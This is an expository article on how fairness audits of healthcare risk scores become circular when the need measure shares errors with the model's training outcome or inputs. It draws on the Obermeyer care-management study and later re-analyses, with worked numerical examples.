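# Circular Need Measures in Fairness Audits of Predictive Models

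## What a need-based fairness audit measures

A need-based fairness audit checks a predictive model that decides, or helps decide, who gets a service. The auditor tests whether people with the same score need the service equally, whatever group they belong to. Nobody can observe need directly, so the auditor uses a recorded quantity instead, such as a count of diagnoses. The audit is circular when that quantity shares content or errors with the score, and it can then clear a model that is being used to give the service to the wrong people.

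Scores of this kind are now routine in American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of the hospitals in a national survey used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 87% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, up from 78% a year earlier. Seventy-four percent evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and 57% evaluated all or most of them. But a bias evaluation can use any of several calculations, most of which do not involve need.

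Care-management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to ration places. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which is to predict each patient's future medical spending and enrol those with the highest predictions.

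Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients and a programme with 3,000 places. The programme is for people who are very ill, so *need* here means how ill a person is. A model gives each patient a number, the *score*, and the 3,000 patients with the highest scores get in. To build the model, developers fitted a formula to past records to predict one recorded quantity from many others. The quantity it predicts, say next year's spending, is the *training outcome*, or label. The variables used to predict it, such as last year's diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays, are the *inputs*, or features.

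That list does not include need. The records depend on both illness and *access*, meaning how easily a person reaches care. Someone who cannot get an appointment produces no bill and no diagnosis. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) notes that autism diagnoses among Hispanic children in California fell after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship. Those policies would not have made autism rarer. An auditor studying need therefore has to choose a *need measure* (called a need proxy in many papers), a recorded quantity that stands in for need, and that choice involves assumptions.

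*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses the terms of social science to describe need as an unobservable construct, like socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, which researchers can only infer from what they observe. Using the cost of care to measure the need for care, for example, assumes that two equally ill people cost the same, which is false if one of them has worse access to care. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in the fairness literature come directly from such mismatches, and that computer scientists tend to miss them because they treat the recorded quantity as the construct itself.

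### Why equal selection and equal accuracy are not enough

The simplest fairness check compares how often the model selects people from each group. Coots and colleagues show a problem with this check using a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer. Guidance recommends a scan for anyone with a risk above 2%. In their data, 74% of Black people, 62% of White people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people were above that threshold. To bring every group to the White rate of 62%, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people. People with the same risk would then get different treatment depending on their group, and a Black person with a 2.4% risk would go without a scan while an Asian person with a 1.3% risk got one.

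Error rates have a similar defect. With the single 2% threshold, the model misses 44% of the Hispanic people with lung cancer and 10% of the Black people with it, although everyone with the same estimated risk gets the same recommendation. The rates differ because the spread of risk differs between the groups. Equal rates are not evidence that the model treats equal need equally, but an institution might still want equal selection for its own sake, particularly where places are scarce. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) accepts that position as defensible.

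All of this assumes that the estimated risks are right for every group. Accuracy figures cannot confirm this, because developers normally compute them against the training outcome. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, based on age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Their data came from a US health survey that also includes a blood test for the whole survey population. A model like this can match doctors' diagnoses closely in every group and still be wrong about the disease, since people who seldom see a doctor are less likely to have a diagnosis. When the researchers counted either a positive blood test or a past diagnosis as diabetes, they found that the model's scores were too low for everyone, and that the gap was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic participants.

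The blood test revealed the fault. The fuller record and the training outcome both count past diagnoses, but any difference between them comes from the test, which did not depend on having a doctor. An audit of need requires a second measurement because no analysis of the diagnoses alone could have found the missing cases.

### The two audit statistics

N stands for need, C for the need measure, S for the score, and A and B for two groups. E[N | S, B] is the average need of people in group B with score S.

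The *within-score gap* is the difference between the two groups' averages at the same score. The true gap, which nobody can compute, is

E[N | S, B] − E[N | S, A],

and the measured gap, which the auditor can compute, puts C in place of N:

E[C | S, B] − E[C | S, A].

A true gap of zero at every score means that each score corresponds to the same average need in both groups. A positive gap at the enrolment cut-off means that people admitted from group B at that score are sicker, on average, than those admitted from group A. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) applied this test to a commercial care-management score because the test is closest to how health systems use the score. The test compares the average need of people with the same score. The reverse comparison, of the average scores of people with equal need, can give a different result when the score is noisy and one group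 is sicker overall, so an auditor should state which comparison the audit used.

The *need-score correlation* measures how closely the ranking of everyone by score matches their ranking by the need measure, without dividing them into groups. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing clinical models before hospitals use them, defines it as Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when people with higher scores tend to have neither higher nor lower measured need.

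A high correlation between score and need is weak evidence of fairness between groups. For example, groups A and B might each have ten people whose needs run from 1 to 10, with a score that equals need in group A and need minus one in group B. At every score the two groups share, the person from group B is one unit needier, yet the correlation between score and need across all twenty people is 0.99. When needs vary widely within each group, a constant penalty on one group barely changes the overall ranking.

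Bellibatlu and colleagues also report a "group need gap", which is a group's average score minus its average on the need measure. It is easy to confuse with the within-score gap. The score and the need measure must be on the same scale. The group need gap also averages over all scores, so it can be zero for a model that scores a group too low near the cut-off and too high elsewhere. For a programme that admits only the top few per cent, the gap near the cut-off matters most.

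### How measurement error enters the gap

The measured gap and the true gap differ by an amount that can be written down exactly. Any need measure equals need plus an error, C = N + (C − N). Taking averages within each group at a given score, and subtracting, gives

E[C | S, B] − E[C | S, A] = (E[N | S, B] − E[N | S, A]) + (E[C − N | S, B] − E[C − N | S, A]).

Among people with the same score, the measured gap between the groups equals the true gap plus the difference in the groups' average measurement error. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any model and any population as long as N and C use the same units. For instance, N could be the number of chronic conditions a person has and C the number on file.

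Suppose that patients at the score where enrolment begins have an average of 4 chronic conditions in group A and 5 in group B. Doctors have recorded nearly all of group A's conditions, but group B sees doctors less often, and its records are missing one condition per person.

| Average at the same score | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions people have (N) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
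| Conditions on file (C) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Measurement error (C − N) | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The auditor sees only the middle row and reports a gap of 0.2 conditions, when the true gap is 1.0. If the file had missed 1.0 condition per person in both groups, the recorded averages would have been 3.0 and 4.0, and the measured gap would have been correct. An inaccurate need measure can therefore still give the correct gap if its average error is the same for both groups at the score in question. If there were no true gap but the recording errors were the same as in the table, the measured gap would be −0.8, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model disadvantages group A.

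A larger audit sample narrows the confidence interval around the measured gap but does not reduce the error term. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with measurements of height. The average of repeated readings from an unbiased ruler approaches the true value as the number of readings grows. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million such profiles would therefore give a very precise but wrong figure for the difference in height between men and women.

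The auditor cannot compute the error term because it contains N. To judge how large the term is, the auditor has to know how the need measure was produced, especially what it has in common with the score.

### Wrong training outcomes and circular audits

An audit becomes circular by one of three routes:

- The need measure is the training outcome itself, as when an auditor uses spending to check a model that predicts spending.
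- The need measure is one of the model's inputs, or the auditor builds it from them, as with a count of the same diagnoses that went into the score.
- The need measure is formally separate from the model but shares causes of error with the training outcome or the inputs, as when poor access lowers both a patient's bills and the number of illnesses on file.

Jacobs and Wallach's account of how to validate a measure already covers part of this. One of their tests is whether the measure predicts other things related to the construct but "not incorporated into the operationalization". That condition excludes the training outcome and the inputs, but it allows both causes and consequences of need. Quantities that meet the condition can still share causes of error with the measure, and Jacobs and Wallach separately warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives "a false sense of security".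 Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending and defines reoffending as a new arrest. Its scores would probably agree well with any other tool built on arrests, but the agreement would give no information about crimes that led to no arrest or arrests of people who had committed no crime.

A wrong training outcome is a defect in the model, whereas circularity is a defect in the audit, though the two often occur together. Researchers usually call the first problem label bias. It arose when developers predicted spending for a programme that was meant for illness. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), mislabelling some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases changed the fairness results much more than reducing the group's share of the data did. The diabetes model of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had a wrong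 training outcome, and the audit exposed it because the blood test supplied information that the diagnoses lacked. If they had compared the scores with doctors' diagnoses again, the audit would have been circular and the same model could have passed. A model with a sensible training outcome can also undergo a circular audit, and a reassuring result would then not show that the model is fair, even if it happens to be.

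Circularity also resembles data leakage, a better-known error in machine learning. Leakage happens when training or testing uses information that would not be available in real use, for example when the same patients appear in both sets of records. The model then looks more accurate than it will be in practice, and Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Kapoor and Narayanan that documents such overstated results across the sciences. A circular audit distorts the finding about fairness even if the developers kept their test patients separate and predicted next year's spending as accurately as they claim. Testing on patients from another hospital will usually expose leakage, but it does not help a circular audit if that hospital records need in the same way as the first, because the new data contain the same error term.

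## Auditing a model against its own training outcome

A model that predicts spending equally well for every group will pass any audit that uses spending as the need measure. The auditor could predict this result without any data on illness.

Let Y stand for the training outcome. A score is *calibrated* for Y when people's average outcome matches the number the model gave them, so that patients with a predicted cost of $8,000 do cost $8,000 on average. If this is true in each group separately, then

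E[Y | S, A] = E[Y | S, B] = S.

An auditor who uses the training outcome as the need measure sets C = Y. The measured gap is then S − S, which is zero at every score. Putting that zero into the gap identity from the previous section gives

E[N | S, B] − E[N | S, A] = −(E[Y − N | S, B] − E[Y − N | S, A]).

Whatever the true gap is, calibration forces the difference in measurement error to cancel it exactly.

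To put need and spending in the same units, let N be what it would cost to treat a person's illness if they had full access to care. Suppose that people in group A get all the care they need and people in group B get only part of it, and that the model predicts both groups' actual spending correctly. Among people with a score of $8,000:

| Share of needed care that group B gets | Average spending, both groups | Average need, group A | Average need, group B | True gap | Measured gap |
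|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 80% | $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

The audit gives the same result in all three rows because the model predicts spending correctly in each. If its inputs include last year's bills, the model can identify low spenders even when their low spending is unrelated to their health, and it must give them low scores to predict their spending accurately.

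The measured gap is also zero whenever the two groups have the same average spending at each score, which is a weaker condition than calibration. A model that overstates everyone's spending by 10% can still meet it. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) calls this condition *sufficiency*, its standard name, and uses it to define a biased training outcome. Roughly, a training outcome is biased if a model could predict it as well as possible for every group and still give equal scores to people with unequal need.

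An audit against the training outcome tests whether a model's errors in predicting that outcome differ between groups. If a model overstated spending for one group only, the audit would show a gap, and an insurer that used the scores to set budgets would want to know. But it is a mistake to read the result as a finding about need.

### The care-management study

In the best-known example, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). Researchers outside a company usually see only the scores its algorithm produces. This team also had the inputs, the training outcome and the patients' later health records, so it could compare the same scores with several measures of need.

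The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients in risk-based insurance contracts from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White with no other race or ethnicity. Together they contributed about 100,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient's data for one calendar year). All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, so lack of coverage cannot explain the differences that follow.

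The algorithm scored each patient once a year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the care-management programme. The hospital sent information to the primary care doctors of patients above the 55th percentile and asked the doctors to consider enrolment.

The inputs were insurance claims data from the previous year: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. The developers excluded race. The training outcome was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

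The algorithm did well when Obermeyer and colleagues checked it against spending. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147, 3% more than White patients' $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, their costs averaged $35,541, 4% more than White patients' $34,059. An auditor with only these figures would have passed the algorithm, or at most noted that it slightly underestimated Black patients' costs.

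When the researchers counted active chronic conditions instead, the result was very different. Across the range of scores, Black patients had more conditions on average than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment begins, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8.

The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Adjusting for the specific illnesses as well as their number reduced the difference to $1,144. Black patients also had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

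Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Average spending on them was also higher, $8,442 against $7,540, but not by enough to match the extra illness. Comparing average spending alone would therefore have shown the disparity in the wrong direction.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared disease severity using blood pressure and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. At equal scores, Black patients had worse results on all five. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Judging by earlier trials and long-term studies, differences of that size are associated with differences in death rates of about 8% and 30%, respectively.

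The score could also have affected these measurements, because patients with high scores were more likely to enter the programme, and the programme might have improved their health within the year. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

To measure the gap's effect on enrolment, they simulated a programme without it. They swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

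The doctors could have corrected some of this, since they knew their patients and had a say in enrolment. But 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, and random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference well within what chance could produce. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores would have produced 26.9%.

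The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. If the programme existed only to find expensive patients, spending would be the need, and the right audit would check the score against it. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of spending as the target reasonable, because part of the programme's purpose is to save money. But the evidence is that care management does not reduce costs overall. It works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

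Using spending as the training outcome was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. That comparison could not show whether cost was a poor measure of need.

### How independent the measures were

The study used several recorded quantities, and they differ in how much they have in common with the algorithm.

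| Recorded quantity | Source | Overlap with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending next year | Insurance claims | It is the training outcome |
| Avoidable spending next year (emergency visits and hospital stays) | Insurance claims | It is part of the training outcome |
| Active chronic conditions | Diagnosis codes in health records | The algorithm reads the previous year's diagnosis codes |
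| Blood pressure | Readings at clinic visits | No readings among the inputs, but only people who visit a clinic have them |
| Blood tests | Laboratory results | No results among the inputs, but only people whose doctor ordered a test have them |

The condition count is better than spending because the developers did not train the algorithm to predict it, but it is still closely related to the inputs. Although the count covers the year after the claims that the algorithm uses, chronic conditions last for years, and a doctor's diagnosis generally appears in both the patient's record and the bill. An illness that no doctor has noticed is missing from both.

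This weakness probably does not threaten the main finding. If Black patients' records omit more illness than White patients' records, the true gap at the 97th percentile is larger than the measured gap of one condition. Differences in recording could explain the gap only if doctors recorded illness more completely for Black patients.

Blood tests are more independent of the algorithm, because a laboratory result does not depend on what a doctor wrote down. But if doctors tested Black patients only when they were already very ill, the averages among tested patients would exaggerate the gap. Under-recording would have the opposite effect on the condition counts, making the gap too small. Both the laboratory results and the condition counts show that Black patients were sicker at the same score, and this agreement is the best evidence in the study. The figure of 46.5% is less well supported,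 because the simulation used only the condition count.

### Re-analyses of the released data

The patients' records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset of patient-years with statistical relationships close to those in the original. Researchers have since used it to test many methods.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, audited the commercial score on all 48,784 patient-years in the release, using separate portions to set up and run the audit. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions by fitting a curve that can only rise as the score rises, then compared the predictions with the recorded conditions of people not used to fit the curve.

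Overall there was no detectable error, with an average prediction of 1.35 conditions and a recorded average of 1.36. This is weak evidence that the score was good, because a curve of this kind matches the average exactly in the data used to fit it. A close match was therefore likely in other rows of the same dataset, even if the score was poor.

The converted score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients, with a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.82. This figure averages over patients at all scores, so it is not directly comparable with the gap of one condition at the 97th percentile. It is consistent with the original sample, where Black patients had 0.7 more active conditions on average but ranked only two percentile points higher on the score. When two groups' scores are that close, nearly all of the difference in their illness appears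 as prediction error.

Modenesi and colleagues also looked for where the errors were by sorting patient-years into five sets with similar values of the variables that predict illness. One set, with a third of the patient-years, consisted mostly of people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. The score underestimated their illness by 0.78 conditions on average, and it overestimated illness in the other four sets. About half of Black patient-years were in the underestimated set, compared with a third of White ones. Some of the racial difference therefore arises because the score underestimates illness in very sick people of any race. But within that set, the score underestimated illness by 0.61 conditions more for Black patients than for White patients, so the mix of patients explains only part of the difference.

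To isolate the effect of the training outcome, the researchers built two models of their own with the same method and inputs, one to predict cost and the other to predict the number of chronic conditions. The Black-White difference in underestimation was 0.47 conditions larger for the cost model (interval 0.35 to 0.58). The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the model trained on conditions showed no such difference.

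Modenesi and colleagues point out that these results describe the synthetic data. The intervals do not include the uncertainty from sampling the original patients.

Mhasawade and colleagues used the same release to show how an audit against spending can make a model worse. They trained a model to predict spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients spent more than Black patients, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. An auditor who looked only at spending would conclude that the model was unfair to White patients. The researchers then tried an obvious remedy, adding race to the inputs so that the model could predict each group's spending correctly. This closed the spending gap at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

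The reason is the cancellation in the gap identity. The model without race had overestimated Black patients' spending, which happened to offset some of the effect of their poorer access to care. Adding race removed the overestimate, so Black patients had to be even sicker to reach a given score. A fairness team that used spending as its measure would have reported the change as an improvement.

### Auditing the repaired model

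The natural fix is to train a new model on recorded illness, usually a count of chronic conditions, instead of spending. If the auditor then checks the new model with the same count, the audit is circular again. The need measure C still equals the training outcome Y, so a well-calibrated model will still show a gap of zero.

In the previous section's example, the files at the enrolment score showed a gap of 0.2 conditions when the true gap was 1.0. Suppose developers retrain the model to predict conditions on file and succeed in both groups, so that people with a score of 4.0 have 4.0 conditions on file whichever group they belong to. If the files still miss 0.2 conditions per person in group A and 1.0 in group B, people with that score really have 4.2 conditions in group A and 5.0 in group B.

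| | Gap on file | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Retraining removed a fifth of the disparity, but the auditor would report that it had removed all of it, because the audit gives the same result in either case.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost, or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The results show how much better a model scores when it is judged on the outcome it was trained to predict. The table gives the share of each outcome accounted for by the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

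| Model trained to predict | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model comes first on the quantity it was built to predict, so a developer could make any of them look best by choosing the matching column. The total-cost model and the conditions model are almost level on avoidable cost, at 18.7% and 18.2%, which neither was built to predict. Even that comparison gives the total-cost model an advantage, because avoidable cost is part of total cost.

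The last column only counts who was selected, so it does not depend on any need measure. The Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the third, which is solid evidence that the training outcome makes a large difference to who gets help. The column does not show whether 26.7% is the right share.

The 26.7% is also consistent with the 46.5% in the earlier simulation. The simulation swapped patients using the conditions they turned out to have, which a real model has to predict at the time of enrolment. It also only replaced White patients with Black ones, whereas a retrained model moves people of both races in and out of the top group.

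The two models built by Modenesi and colleagues need the same care. The model trained on chronic conditions left a Black-White difference of 0.13 conditions, which implies about 0.60 for the model trained on cost, a reduction of more than three-quarters. But the researchers measured the difference in recorded chronic conditions, which only the first model was trained to predict. The remaining 0.13 describes how well that model predicts its own target for Black and White patients, and does not measure conditions that doctors never recorded.

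A similar question applies to the most widely repeated result of the 2019 study, an 84% reduction in bias. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the method but replaced future cost as the training outcome with "an index variable that combined health prediction with cost prediction". The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

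The 84% is therefore based on the count of active chronic conditions. The article does not give the formula for the index that the new model was trained to predict. In the researchers' own experiments, "health" as a training outcome meant a count of chronic conditions. If the index used something similar, the audit was circular, but only partly, because the index also included cost. The article compares blood pressure and blood tests with the original score but reports no such comparison for the revised score, where it would have been most informative.

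The 84% is the reduction in Black patients' excess of recorded conditions at equal scores. How much the gap in actual illness shrank is unknown. This qualification is easily lost when others repeat the figure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, for example, reports that the change decreased bias by 84% but does not mention what the researchers counted.

### Leaving inputs out

An organisation cannot always change the training outcome, because it may have years of spending data and nothing better. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proposes keeping the flawed training outcome in this situation and removing some of the inputs.

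This goes against the usual advice. An extra input normally makes predictions better or leaves them alone, so developers tend to include everything they have. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the advice can fail when the training outcome is not the thing that matters. Let X be the inputs a model keeps and Z the input in question. P(X) is the best prediction of the training outcome Y without Z, and P(X, Z) is the best prediction with it. The effect of adding Z on the average squared error *for need* is

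E[(P(X, Z) − N)²] − E[(P(X) − N)²] = (E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]) − 2E[Cov(P(X, Z), N | X)].

A positive total means that adding Z makes the model worse at predicting need. The part in brackets is how much Z improves the prediction of the training outcome, which is never negative. The covariance shows whether, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the changes Z makes to the score go in the same direction as need. If they go in the opposite direction or are unrelated to need, the total cannot be negative, and the model predicts need at least as well without Z. In that case, the more Z improves the prediction of spending, the more it worsens the prediction of need.

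Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses on file, but one spent much more last year because she lives near a specialist. Last year's spending predicts next year's well, so a model that includes it will score her higher. She is no sicker than the other patient, and may be healthier if the other patient has undiagnosed illnesses.

The result does not justify removing inputs in general. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that extra inputs help when the training outcome differs from need only by random noise unrelated to any input. To tell the two situations apart, a developer has to know how each input relates to need, and cannot learn this from the training data alone because the data do not include need.

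For their health care test, the researchers trained two models on the released synthetic data to predict future medical costs. The larger model had 150 inputs, including past spending and the patient's age, sex and race. The smaller one had 128, all describing the patient's current health. The researchers defined need as having at least three chronic diseases in the following year and counted how many such patients each model would enrol. The smaller model enrolled more of them at every programme size tested, up to about 20,000 places, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

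The formula is not circular, because it is true for any quantity one calls need. The test on patients is more open to that objection. It avoids the problem of the retrained models, because both models predicted cost and neither was trained to predict the audit measure. But "at least three chronic diseases" means at least three on record, and the smaller model's inputs are mostly the previous year's version of that record. Without spending and demographics, that model can rank people only by their recorded health, and the test then measures which model is better at finding recorded illness.

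The experiment shows that including past spending and demographic variables makes a cost model rank the patients with the most diagnoses lower. It provides much weaker evidence about patients whose illnesses are not recorded, since both models will tend to give them low scores. The smaller model might be better for these patients too, as the example of the specialist suggests, but a count of diagnoses cannot show whether it is.

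The three re-analyses of the released data agree, but they are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same synthetic patients and measure need by the same chronic conditions. Mhasawade and colleagues state that they assume the condition count is an unbiased measure of health, and that their method needs at least one such measure. If the error in the count depends on race, all three studies share that error.

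## When the need measure is one of the model's inputs

An auditor who distrusts spending as a measure of need will usually turn to other available records, most of which are inputs to the model. A count of recorded diagnoses is a common choice. But the model computes its score from these inputs, so comparing the score with one of them partly compares the input with itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues list "a feature already used in training" among the common mistakes in choosing a need measure.

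The harm from the overlap depends on how the model uses the input. The invented examples below are small enough to check by hand. In the first two, need is the number of chronic conditions a person has, and D is the number on file.

### Under-recording that the audit cannot detect

Suppose the score is D, as in a points system that adds one point per recorded diagnosis. Doctors have recorded every condition that group A's patients have. Each patient in group B has one condition that no doctor has recorded, so need equals D in group A and D + 1 in group B.

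| People with a score of 3 | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions people have (N) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Conditions on file (D) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Measurement error (D − N) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Everyone with a score of 3 has three conditions on file by construction, so an auditor who uses D as the need measure finds no gap, even though people in group B are sicker by one condition. If the files missed five conditions per person in group B, the true gap would be 5, the difference in error would be −5, and the measured gap would still be zero.

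An audit against the training outcome also finds no gap, but only if the model predicts that outcome equally well for both groups. The audit against D would find no gap even if the score were useless for predicting spending, hospital stays or anything else. The same is true of any score that depends on D alone and rises with it.

Equally good records for both groups might not fix this. Suppose need is the true number of conditions a person has, which averages 3 in group A and 4 in group B, and that in both groups the number on file is the true number plus a random error that averages zero. If need and error are normally distributed with the same variance, the average need of people with a given count lies halfway between that count and their group's average. People with 4 conditions on file have an average need of 3.5 in group A and 4.0 in group B. A count of 4 is more often an overcount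 in group A because fewer people there are that ill.

The true gap is therefore 0.5, and the audit with D again gives a gap of zero. D's errors average zero in each group as a whole, but among people with a score of 4 they average +0.5 in group A and zero in group B. A second need measure, even one as noisy as D, would show the gap if its errors were random and unrelated to D's. For these people, it would average 3.5 in group A and 4.0 in group B.

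### What an input can still reveal

Most real scores use many inputs, so people with the same score can have different values of D. Suppose developers train a model to predict next year's spending from two inputs, D and last year's spending. Last year's spending predicts next year's so well that the model gives D no weight, and the score equals last year's spending. Patients in group A cost $1,000 per recorded condition, while those in group B, who have worse access to care, cost $800. As before, each person in group B has one condition missing from the file.

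At a score of 4,000, people in group A have 4 conditions on file and people in group B have 5. The auditor measures a gap of 1 and rightly concludes that spending understates illness in group B. But people in group B actually have 6 conditions, so the true gap is 2. By using this input, the auditor detects the bad training outcome but misses the under-recording. The condition count in the care-management study could work the same way, even though the algorithm used diagnosis codes, because it also used detailed costs.

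The more weight the model gives D, the smaller the gap in D an audit finds between groups with the same score. Suppose the score is a weighted average of last year's spending and $1,000 times D. At a score of 4,000, people in group A still have 4 conditions on file. With equal weights, people in group B, where each recorded condition adds 900 to the score, have 4,000 ÷ 900 = 4.44 on file.

| Weight on D | Group A, on file | Group B, on file | Measured gap | True gap |
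|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.44 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Moving weight from spending to D halves the true gap but reduces the measured gap to zero. The model retrained on recorded conditions also had no measured gap, although some of the disparity remained.

The same thing happens with any score that adds up its inputs. Write the score as S = wD + R, where w is the weight on D and R is everything else in the score. Among people with the same score, wD and R must add up to the same total, so if one group has more of the first it has less of the second:

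E[D | S, B] − E[D | S, A] = −(E[R | S, B] − E[R | S, A]) / w.

The gap in D equals the gap in the rest of the score, with its sign reversed, divided by D's weight. An auditor who measures it learns whether D and the other inputs disagree about the two groups. That comparison is useful if the other inputs include something suspect, such as spending, but it cannot reveal illness that no input reflects.

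All these examples assume that the disadvantaged group's files are missing more conditions. The error is reversed if those files list conditions that people do not have. Clinics that are paid more for sicker patients have a reason to leave old or doubtful diagnoses on file. Suppose each person in group B has one such extra diagnosis and no missing ones. In the first example, people with a score of 3 would then actually have 3 conditions in group A and 2 in group B, so the measured gap of zero would hide an advantage for group B. In the spending example, people with a score of 4,000 would actually have 4 conditions in both groups, but the auditor would report a disadvantage for group B that does not exist.

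An auditor who treats a gap in recorded illness as a lower limit, as seemed reasonable in the care-management study, therefore needs evidence from outside the audit about how clinics keep records.

### Inflated correlations

Overlap also distorts the correlation between need and the score. Suppose need has a variance of 1 across the population, D equals need plus a random error with a variance of 1, and the score ranks people by D. Let M be a second need measure with as much error as D, but with errors unrelated to D's. D and M each have a variance of 2. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, and every covariance needed here is 1 except that of D with itself, which is 2.

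| The score (D) compared with | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 1 / √(2 × 1) | 0.71 |
| D | 2 / √(2 × 2) | 1.00 |
| M | 1 / √(2 × 2) | 0.50 |

These are ordinary correlations. If everything is normally distributed, Spearman's rank correlations are very similar, at 0.69, 1.00 and 0.48.

The audit with D makes the model look better than it is, while the audit with M makes it look worse, even though D and M are equally accurate. Only the error from M has a standard remedy, the *correction for unreliability* (also called correction for attenuation). The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in need, which for M is 1/2, or 0.5. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability gives the true value, 0.50 / √0.5 = 0.71.

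An auditor can estimate the reliability by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. This works if the errors in the two sets of results are unrelated. If both readings miss the same illnesses, the measure will look more reliable than it is, and the corrected correlation will be too low. Averaging the two readings helps less, raising the correlation in this example from 0.50 to 0.58 before any correction.

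Psychologists who design hiring tests have used the correction for about a century. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from the 1920s, gives the formula and warns against using the corrected value to predict one variable from another. The corrected 0.71 describes how closely the score follows need, but the score's correlation with a person's reading on M is still 0.50. The within-score gap doesn't need the correction, because random errors unrelated to the score average out.

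The correction for unreliability fails completely when the measure shares its errors with the score. D also has a reliability of 0.5, so correcting its correlation gives 1.00 / √0.5 = 1.41, and no correlation can exceed 1. An impossible value would alert the auditor, but with a smaller overlap the corrected figure can be wrong and still look plausible.

### How the overlap grows with weight

Suppose the model has a second input, X, which measures need with the same amount of error as D, and that the errors in X are unrelated to those in D. The score is a weighted average of D and X.

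| Weight on D | Weight on X | True correlation with need | Correlation with D | Correlation with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
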